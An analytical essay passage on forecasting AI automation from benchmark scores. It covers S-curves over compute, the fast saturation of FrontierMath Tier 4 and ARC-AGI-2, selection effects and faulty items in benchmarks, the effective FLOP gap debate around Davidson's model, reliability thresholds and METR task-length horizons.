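### Shared abilities and separate thresholds

Even if one number predicts most scores, benchmarks can have very different thresholds. A high-jump bar at 1 metre and another at 2 metres test the same ability, but far more people can clear the first.

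*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) gave earlier evidence that a few shared abilities explain most of the differences in models' benchmark scores. The paper applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models, to published models' scores on a range of benchmarks. Three combinations explained about 97% of the variation. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family of models, all three rose linearly with the logarithm of compute.

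*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) replaces compute in the S-curve with these shared abilities. Ability grows with scale at its own rate in each model family, but the link from ability to benchmark score is the same for all families. The shared abilities predicted scores on more complex tasks better than compute or model size did, including tasks that test some of the abilities Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

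The number of shared abilities can't be used to infer how far apart the thresholds are. In the formula for the S-curve, the log-odds of a score, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), equal a × (C − D), so changing D adds the same constant to every model's log-odds. Principal component analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average, which removes that constant. Two benchmarks whose midpoints are 6 OOMs apart would therefore look just as closely related as two with the same midpoint.

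Benchmarks with widely separated thresholds can appear to measure separate abilities when raw scores are used instead of log-odds. Take two benchmarks with a log-odds slope of 1 per OOM and midpoints at 10²² and 10²⁸ FLOP, and six models spaced evenly on a log scale from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰ FLOP. The two sets of raw scores have a correlation of only 0.58, because one benchmark has nearly saturated before the other starts to rise. Principal component analysis would attribute about a fifth of the variation to a second factor, even though compute alone determines every score.

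Benchmarks can have similar compute thresholds without depending on a shared ability. For example, models could improve at translation and chess for unrelated reasons and still reach 50% on both at 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Thresholds that move

A single scale also assumes that better algorithms help equally on every benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this. It combines about 5,000 existing evaluations of openly available models with more than 2,000 new ones, covering releases from 2022 to March 2026. Most of the models were variants trained further from a common base, and the study placed each variant on the compute axis at its base model's compute.

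Zhang and colleagues wanted to estimate the best score that developers could reliably reach with a given amount of compute, so they fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores. Their loss function penalises the curve much more for passing below a good model than for passing above a poor one. They did not use the maximum because a single outlier can set it. For example, one variant of a tiny Llama model scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best variant scored 36%.

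The table shows the scores they estimate developers can reach with 10²⁴ FLOP of initial training.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning over several steps | 54% |
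| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

None of the six benchmarks has saturated at this level of compute, and raw scores understate the differences between them because guessing is easier on some than on others. GPQA questions have four options, while most MMLU-Pro questions have ten. After correcting for guessing, with 100% as the best possible score, GPQA comes to about 23% and MMLU-Pro to about 51%.

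Zhang and colleagues studied saturation using model size instead of compute. In the latest period, the best models with 13 billion parameters reached about 94% on MATH Level 5 but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. Their fitted formula implies that a model would need about 90 times as many parameters, or more than a trillion, to reach 90% on MMLU-Pro. With proportionally more training text, that would take almost 4 OOMs more compute. This extrapolates far beyond the model sizes in their data, but it gives an idea of how far apart the two benchmarks saturate.

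They then tested whether the S-curves shift over time. They sorted the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and checked it against models from the next. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share of newer models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. Too many newer models scored above the curve on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. The mathematics curve kept advancing with later models, mainly at the high end of compute.

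Comparing neighbouring periods is a lenient test, because an S-curve would shift by only about 0.2 OOMs in three months even if algorithms became six times as efficient every year. But the models released up to March 2026 also stayed mostly below the old curves, except on mathematics, and by then a sixfold yearly gain should have shifted the curves by about 0.8 OOMs. Developers of open models therefore seem to have gained much less from better algorithms on knowledge-heavy tests than the average sixfold yearly gain suggests.

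In mathematics, later training clearly lowered the compute needed for a given score, by so much that a fixed threshold makes little sense. Training a model with 13 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The curve fitted to all the periods together puts the attainable score on MATH Level 5 at about 54% for that much compute, while the latest models of that size reach 94%. The 54% figure averages over time, so the two aren't directly comparable.

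Among closed models with known compute, scores on MATH Level 5 and the mock AIME problems did not rise with initial training compute, while GPQA scores rose clearly. Zhang and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to the open models' scores. The first three components explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose with compute, whereas Ruan and colleagues found that all three rose with compute within each model family. A researcher can still put the mathematics and science benchmarks on one difficulty scale, but can convert only the science benchmark's position into initial training compute.

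### The fast saturation of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2

FrontierMath Tier 4 began as a set of 50 research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best Tier 4 score of 6.3%, from OpenAI's o4-mini. Other counts put the best score at about 5%.

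| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The January score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the June score from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated.

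If effective compute grew 15- to 30-fold a year, consistent with the estimates of 16-fold and 26-fold from Ho and colleagues' data, it grew by 1.4 to 1.7 OOMs over the 14 months from July 2025 to September 2026. On a logistic curve, log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They rise by 6.6 from 5% to 97.6% and by 4.4, two thirds as much, from 10% to 90%. Tier 4 would therefore have gone from 10% to 90% over 0.9 to 1.1 OOMs, a slope of 4 to 5 in log-odds per OOM.

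ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, saturated about as fast. Its best score also took 14 months to climb, from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. The same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude for the climb from 10% to 90%.

The thresholds for FrontierMath's tiers were also close together. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to early graduate mathematics, yet Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on them and 88% on Tier 4. If ability kept rising at the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, models passed 50% on Tier 4 at only 0.2 to 0.5 units above GPT-5, or roughly 0.6 to 1.2 OOMs. This supports Ho and colleagues' suspicion that they had overestimated the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks.

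The conversion to orders of magnitude of compute is only illustrative, because nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went into these models. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, one explanation for a gap in the data was that figures for closed models are scarce, especially for recent ones. The growth rate of 15- to 30-fold is extrapolated from earlier trends and is itself partly derived from benchmark scores.

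In June 2026, Epoch AI also corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7 (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). If no model could have earned credit on those 19 problems, the highest possible score on the original set was 62%. The July 2025 score of 6.3% would then rescale to about 10%, and GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% to 50%. The climb from 10% to 90% would take 1.0 to 1.3 OOMs instead of 0.9 to 1.1. The midpoint would change more, moving to January 2026, several months earlier than the uncorrected scores suggest.

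Epoch AI also tested the models under different conditions. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand through the ChatGPT website because of technical problems, but ran Claude Fable 5 with Epoch's standard software at maximum reasoning effort. Longer reasoning during the test uses no extra training compute, so any gain from it makes the curve look steeper.

A more basic problem is that developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to improve mathematical reasoning, and the curves of Zhang and colleagues moved most on mathematics. If algorithms improved faster for mathematics than for other tasks, the effective compute relevant to Tier 4 grew faster than average, and the climb from 10% to 90% covered more OOMs than calculated. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improving by a factor of 1 to 50 a year, effective compute would grow by 0.8 to 2.7 OOMs over the 14 months, and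 the climb would take between 0.5 and 1.8 OOMs.

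## From a sample of benchmarks to the range of paid work

The effective FLOP gap concerns all paid mental work, of which benchmarks are a small and unusual sample. Researchers choose benchmarks to compare models, and many have no counterpart in any job. If the compute thresholds of the easiest and hardest benchmarks are 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) apart, those of the easiest and hardest paid tasks could be much further apart or much closer together.

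### Benchmarks stay close to the models of their day

A test is useless for comparing models if they all score 0% or all score 100%, so developers drop it or never write it. As a result, current models can partly solve most of the benchmarks in use at any one time.

On an S-curve with a slope of 1, a model scores between 10% and 90% only if its compute is within 2.2 OOMs of the benchmark's midpoint. If researchers keep only benchmarks on which the best model scores in that range, all the midpoints lie within a window 4.4 OOMs wide. Ten benchmarks drawn at random from it would span about 3.6 OOMs on average, whether the available tasks span 8 OOMs or 20. Finnveden's graphs of GPT-3's task categories spanned 4 to 5 OOMs, not much more than this selection rule alone would produce.

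Davidson added 2 OOMs to his reading of those graphs to allow for selection and for the greater variety of paid work. The graphs can't show whether 2 is the right number. If paid tasks span 8 OOMs, researchers who see only the 3.6 OOMs inside the window should add more than 4. If paid tasks span only 3 OOMs, they fit inside the window and researchers should add nothing.

Some developers also keep only the questions that a test model got wrong. Finnveden explains in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* that they do this because models often solve language benchmarks surprisingly early by exploiting statistical regularities in the questions.

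Suppose the thresholds of a benchmark's questions are spread evenly on a log scale from 10²⁰ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and its developers discard every question that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can solve. The midpoint rises from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the standard deviation falls from 2.3 orders of magnitude to 1.2. The benchmark now seems to require 100 times as much compute, and its questions seem closer in difficulty, although the kind of question has not changed. ANLI's developers filtered questions this way over three rounds, and ANLI is the benchmark on which GPT-3 did worst.

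Finnveden thought that continued filtering could leave benchmarks made up of narrow questions that are especially hard for AI and rarely come up in real work. Neural networks are unlikely to match people on every task at the same time, so he expected some tasks to remain too hard for AI long after it had transformed the economy. He didn't see filtering as a problem for the benchmarks of 2020. Where it does have this effect, it makes the top of the range look too high, because the effective FLOP gap should not include questions that nobody is paid to answer.

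### Why a series of benchmarks looks evenly spaced

Developers usually write a new benchmark when models are close to saturating the old one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, with SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Models have improved quickly on SWE-Bench Pro too. According to OpenAI, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

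Mathematics has followed a similar course. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) introduces a harder test of 68 unsolved conjectures, which Bloom chose from 652 open problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty. To earn credit, a model must prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Astra scored 3% on this test.

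If researchers always write the next benchmark from tasks just beyond the best current model, successive benchmarks will have rising, fairly evenly spaced thresholds, even if most paid work has nearly the same threshold. Suppose 99% of paid work has thresholds clustered around 10²⁶ FLOP, with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOMs, and the thresholds of the other 1% are spread evenly on a log scale from 10²⁰ to 10³⁰. A benchmark needs only a few hundred questions, so the 1% supplies enough at every level. If each new benchmark uses tasks 1 OOM beyond the best current model, researchers will write nine benchmarks, with midpoints at 10²¹, 10²² and so on up to 10²⁹, as the best model advances from 10²⁰ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

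| Best model | Benchmarks on which it scores at least 50% | Share of paid work it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 of 9 | 0.4% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 of 9 | 3% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6 of 9 | 50% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7 of 9 | 97% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 of 9 | 99.8% |

Nearly all of the work becomes possible between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, but someone who looked only at the benchmarks would expect each OOM to add about a ninth of it. The researchers would have produced the same nine benchmarks if paid work were spread evenly over 10 OOMs, because their rule for writing the next test produces even spacing either way.

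This affects Finnveden's graphs less than it affects comparisons of benchmarks from different years. His categories all came from a single paper, so the window around GPT-3 probably made their spread too narrow. Scales that combine old and new benchmarks, such as Ho and colleagues', include tests from many successive windows, so their total spread depends partly on how long researchers have been writing benchmarks.

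### Faulty questions

Some questions look hard only because the marking is wrong. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

The errors affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. If no model could earn credit on those problems, the highest possible score was 57%. GPT-5's score of 25% to 27% would then be 44% to 47% of what was achievable, which is already close to the midpoint. On a curve with a slope of 1, the correction brings the midpoint about 0.9 OOMs closer to GPT-5.

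OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. If models can't pass any of those problems, the best possible score is about 84%, and no amount of compute gets a model to a raw score of 90%. Lower thresholds also rise. With a slope of 1, a raw score of 80% comes 3.1 OOMs after the midpoint instead of 1.4.

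The audited problems would have looked like the hardest in the benchmark, and more than half of them had faulty tests. Faulty tests therefore distort the top of the difficulty distribution most, the part that matters most for the effective FLOP gap.

But models can sometimes pass faulty items. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for some SWE-bench problems, presumably because the code was in its training data. A model that remembers the fix can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions. OpenAI later judged about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks to be broken too. The best score on the public tasks was 80.3%, so if the same share of the public tasks is broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Subtracting all the faulty items from the maximum score would therefore overcorrect.

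### Is the benchmark spread a lower bound?

Even flawless benchmarks would leave out most kinds of paid work. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of Davidson's work, argues that the spread across benchmarks is therefore a lower bound on the effective FLOP gap. The reviewer treats the gap as the difference between the highest and lowest altitudes in Moravec's landscape. A survey of only part of the landscape can miss the highest and lowest points, but it can't find a difference larger than the true one.

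The reviewer therefore concludes that Davidson was wrong to average his benchmark estimate with his others. If one argument shows that the gap is at least 2 OOMs and another shows that it is at least 5, the gap is at least 5, and averaging the two to 3.5 discards information. The reviewer regards the brain-size comparisons as lower bounds too, possibly very loose ones.

The reviewer illustrates the point about brains with a graph of tasks. One axis is the lowest IQ a person needs to do a task, and the other is how hard the task is for machines relative to people. Comparing people of different IQs measures movement along only the first axis, but automation has to cover both, so it will take longer than the IQ comparison suggests.

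The highest minimum in Davidson's table, more than 5 OOMs, comes from the argument about how much activity a system needs to learn from. Someone who distrusted that argument, as Davidson partly did, would instead use the comparison between domains, which gives a minimum of 3 OOMs and a best guess of 5. Either way, the reviewer's rule would raise the central estimate of 4.

One problem with the rule is that taking the largest of several uncertain lower bounds tends to select one that is too high. If five estimates of a true lower bound of 3 OOMs each had a random error of about 1.5 OOMs, the largest would be 4.7 OOMs on average.

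The benchmark spread is a lower bound on the spread of paid work only if researchers measure it accurately and the benchmarks resemble paid tasks. Errors in extrapolated curves push thresholds apart, and adversarial questions and faulty marking raise the top of the range. The measured spread can therefore be larger than the spread of paid work.

The third problem is that Davidson's gap starts at 20% of tasks, but the reviewer measures from the easiest task. If thresholds follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, the distance from the 1st to the 99th percentile is 7.0 OOMs, and from the 20th to the 99th it is 4.8. An unusually easy benchmark may resemble tasks well below the 20% point, which the gap excludes.

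### Progress within one domain

The reviewer also objects to Davidson's use of progress within a single domain, such as Go. AI has already crossed the whole human range in some domains without entering it in others, so the width of the range in one domain doesn't show how far apart different domains are.

Davidson's Go figures come from Elo ratings, which measure players' strength from game results. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go system, by roughly 300 to 700 points. Crossing that range therefore takes 4 to 9 doublings, or 1 to 3 OOMs.

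Amateurs don't get paid for playing, so Davidson also measured the range from just below professional level, about 2,400 points, to the top, 3,800. This narrower range halves the estimate to between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs. The reviewer similarly argues that the full range of human skill can overstate the gap, since only the very best Go players make a living from the game.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers similar estimates for other skills, measuring gains in standard deviations of human ability within a profession. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. GPT-4 scored about 1 standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams, with an estimated 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute. At that rate, going from the median to the best would take roughly 5 OOMs or more. Progress in Go was faster, at 2 to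 4 standard deviations per OOM, so the same gain would take 1.3 to 2.5 OOMs. The author calls these estimates speculative and the error bars huge.

Language benchmarks suggest slower progress. Davidson read several scaling studies as showing that 2 OOMs of training compute raise scores on large mixtures of tasks by 10 to 40 points. At that rate, going from 20% to 90% would take between 3.5 and 14 OOMs. Because these mixtures cover many domains, this range also includes some of the differences between domains.

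Davidson raised this estimate to 5 OOMs to allow for the narrowness of single domains, but the reviewer would rather drop this line of evidence. Domain studies still show how far apart beginner and expert versions of the same work are, and paid work includes both. If one kind of work spans 2 OOMs, the gap across all kinds can hardly be smaller, unless employers value only a narrow band of skill in each.

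Go can also help measure the distance between domains. Redwood Research guesses that the best Go system anyone could train with 10²⁵ FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where AI first beat the best human. Models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP still can't do every job. If the guess is right, the hardest paid tasks need at least 3 OOMs more effective compute than beating the best human at Go.

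### Tasks that are not about language

Nearly all of the benchmarks in Finnveden's graphs test language. To estimate how much wider the range might be, Davidson compared two systems of similar size. GPT-1 has 117 million parameters, and OpenAI used about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train it on text. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, has 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, about 4 OOMs more.

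AlphaStar learned partly by playing against a league of other versions of itself, which takes a lot of compute, and its training data was noisier. It also had to learn from much longer stretches of activity before it could tell whether a decision had worked. Davidson thought systems trained by reinforcement learning typically need several orders of magnitude more compute than language models of the same size. If some paid tasks require reinforcement learning and others only the kind of training language models get, he would expect a gap of more than 4 orders of magnitude.

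The reviewer would add this difference to the others. If language tasks are spread over 4 OOMs, game-like tasks are spread just as widely, and every game-like task needs 4 OOMs more compute, then the easiest language task and the hardest game-like task are more than 8 OOMs apart. The reviewer says this matters only if both kinds of task are economically relevant.

The comparison holds the number of parameters fixed, but models of the same size can differ in usefulness. GPT-1 could do almost no paid work, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II at an expert level. The 4 OOMs measure the difference in compute between two training methods, which may be larger or smaller than the difference between the thresholds of two useful tasks.

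The penalty also seems smaller when reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained on text. Khatri and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took less than 4% as much compute as the initial training. That saving may be temporary. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. Tasks that depend on much more reinforcement learning could therefore have very high thresholds, even if recent gains took relatively little compute.

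### When half a job can't be automated

Some of Davidson's evidence points to a smaller gap. In his toy example of jobs drawn from 100 elementary tasks, AI becomes useful in nearly all jobs at about the same time. Partial help may also be worth little. For example, an AI that can write presentation slides from a well-structured plan helps little if someone must first spend hours putting the plan into the right format.

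Davidson's one-year limit on adjusting to AI strengthens this effect. With several decades to adjust, companies could use much less complete systems. But in his model, AI crosses even a large gap in less than 20 years.

The reviewer doubts that a smaller gap represents these adoption delays well. Both shorten the transition, but they could produce very different paths. AI that improves its own software could make progress accelerate very steeply, but only if each improvement comes into use almost immediately. If companies need at least several months to adopt anything new, the delay limits how fast progress can go, while a smaller gap sets no such limit. The reviewer would model the delays directly.

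Davidson expected the delays to be uneven, with rules and practical difficulties holding back AI research and chip manufacturing less than most industries. Partly capable AI could then speed up AI development while most offices hardly used it. A single smaller gap can't represent both the early speedup and the slow adoption, since it delays useful AI everywhere. The barriers are therefore a reason to expect sudden adoption in ordinary jobs, but weaker evidence that the tasks' thresholds are close together.

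### Reliability

Benchmark thresholds usually refer to a score of around 90%, but employers may need much higher or somewhat lower accuracy. A language researcher raised this with Finnveden after he published his forecasts, arguing that for many applications, factors other than benchmark performance decide whether automation pays, at least until accuracy reaches something like 99.99%. Ordinary software relies on each component working exactly as specified, so one unreliable part can cause failures elsewhere. People in responsible jobs also have to justify their decisions and answer for them.

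The researcher gave the example of journalism, where writing something that reads like a news article is a small part of the work. A reporter also decides what is newsworthy, builds relationships with sources, agrees with them on how their words can be used, and judges whom to trust. It isn't clear how anyone would turn all of that into questions with answers.

Finnveden agreed about high-stakes cases such as self-driving cars but thought an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be acceptable for many other tasks. People use Google Translate and spell checkers even though they are less than 99% reliable. He also suspected that benchmark questions are harder and more ambiguous than everyday requests, so that 90% accuracy on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use.

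The researcher was not persuaded, because models had already roughly matched human scores on SuperGLUE without transforming anything. Human scores on some of these tests are low because the people labelling the questions disagree. A model that matches those scores may be no more reliable than the labellers, and nobody would trust such answers where the result mattered. Turning a paid task into a faithful benchmark is a large part of automating it, so the tasks researchers can test cleanly may be the ones companies can already automate.

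The table shows roughly how far beyond a task's midpoint models have to go to reach each level of reliability, assuming success follows a logistic curve.

| Reliability required | Slope of 1 | Slope of 2 | Slope of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 OOMs | 1.1 OOMs | 0.5 OOMs |
| 99% | 4.6 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs | 1.1 OOMs |
| 99.9% | 6.9 OOMs | 3.5 OOMs | 1.7 OOMs |
| 99.99% | 9.2 OOMs | 4.6 OOMs | 2.3 OOMs |

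Two tasks with the same midpoint can therefore have very different thresholds. A task that needs 99.99% reliability becomes possible 7 OOMs after one that needs 90% if the slope is 1, but less than 2 OOMs after it if the slope is 4. Finnveden's guess about everyday requests can be interpreted similarly. If a model that scores 90% on a benchmark gets 99% of ordinary requests right, then with a slope of 1 those requests are 2.4 OOMs easier than the benchmark.

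These distances depend on the very top of the curve, where the evidence is weakest. Employers can also get reliability in other ways, such as having a person check the output or running the model several times. Where checking is cheap, 90% reliability may be enough. Differences in required reliability widen the spread of paid tasks, but benchmarks that saturate at 90% can't show by how much.

### Measuring with task length instead

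The time a task takes a person provides a check that doesn't depend on comparing benchmarks. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes 50% of the time. In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon is 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, a 61-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings.

A forecaster who works on the AI Futures model of AI timelines put the same step at 10,000-fold in effective compute, or 4 OOMs. At that rate, each doubling of the horizon takes about 0.67 OOMs. We can take the longest tasks to last a working month, which METR's Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum is around 167 hours. Going from a one-minute task to a month-long one takes 13.3 doublings, so tasks in that range would span about 9 OOMs of effective compute.

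That estimate is probably too high. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart, so a gap of 4 OOMs would mean that effective compute grew about 45-fold a year. On Ho and colleagues' scale the same step was 2.7 OOMs, or about 13-fold a year, and Redwood Research puts the usual rate at about 15-fold. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both estimated that horizons were doubling about every four months. The results in the table are calculated directly from these inputs, plus a faster rate of 30-fold a year for comparison.

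| Basis for the conversion | OOMs per doubling of task length | From one minute to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 as 4 OOMs | 0.67 | 9.0 OOMs |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 as 2.7 OOMs, from Ho and colleagues' scale | 0.46 | 6.0 OOMs |
| Doubling every four months, compute growing 15-fold a year | 0.39 | 5.2 OOMs |
| Doubling every four months, compute growing 30-fold a year | 0.49 | 6.5 OOMs |

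The rows all use METR's horizons, so they are not independent. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A cut of that size to GPT-5's horizon would raise the first estimate from 9.0 to about 9.5. The uncertainty is larger for the longest tasks, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The last tenfold increase in length, up to a working month, is therefore an extrapolation.

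Paid work isn't spread evenly over task lengths. If it were, on a logarithmic scale from one minute to one month, the shortest fifth would consist of tasks under about 6 minutes. The gap from 20% to 100% would then be four fifths of the total, or 4 to 7 OOMs of compute. If nearly all paid work consisted of tasks lasting between an hour and a 40-hour week, the whole range would cover only 2 to 4 OOMs. These estimates depend on how work is divided into tasks, since a month-long project can also be counted as many short tasks.

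Kinniment noted that a model typically needs to be more than 50% reliable on longer tasks to be useful. In Hilton's model of task length, a model succeeds 90% of the time on tasks a ninth as long as those it completes half the time. Requiring 90% reliability on month-long tasks, but still only 50% on one-minute tasks, would add about 1.2 to 2.1 orders of magnitude to the estimates in the table.

Developers can't easily make up for missing training compute by letting a weaker model work longer. According to the AI Futures forecaster, GPT-4o levels off at tasks of around 10 minutes however much text it produces, while GPT-5 gets past 2 hours. This suggests that long tasks have higher training thresholds, at least among METR's tasks. But those tasks are also a sample, so difficulty unrelated to length doesn't show up on this scale. For example, judging in one minute whether a witness is lying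 may be harder for AI than a week of routine programming.

### Measuring with money

Davidson also tried a cruder method based on what AI was already worth. Market estimates suggested that the value added by AI was doubling about every two years, while the largest training runs grew about tenfold in the same time. He said he didn't know how reliable the market figures were.

World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers, so automating 1% of that work would be worth about $500 billion a year. Davidson supposed that the systems of 2022, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could add that much value. If each doubling of value took another OOM of training compute, AI would need more than 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP to reach 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson used this estimate only to place the start of the gap between 20% and 100%. Continuing the same trend across the gap would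 take 2.3 more doublings, or 2.3 OOMs of training compute. The figure would be higher in effective compute, because algorithms improved over the same period, and lower if each OOM came to add more value than the last.

Most of the automation would also come late under this trend. AI would go from 20% to 40% of the work over one OOM and from 40% to 80% over the next. That is a more clustered distribution than Finnveden's graphs suggest, but it assumes that a trend seen while AI did at most about 1% of the work continues until full automation.

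When a task becomes much cheaper to do, its share of the economy tends to shrink. The reviewer gives the example of machine translation, which may now have an artificially low value because software does it so cheaply. Weighting tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020 therefore gives little weight to work that computers had already taken over, and the reviewer suggests repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010. Older weights would count easy tasks more heavily, so AI would pass the 20% mark with less compute, and the measured gap would be wider even though no task had become harder.
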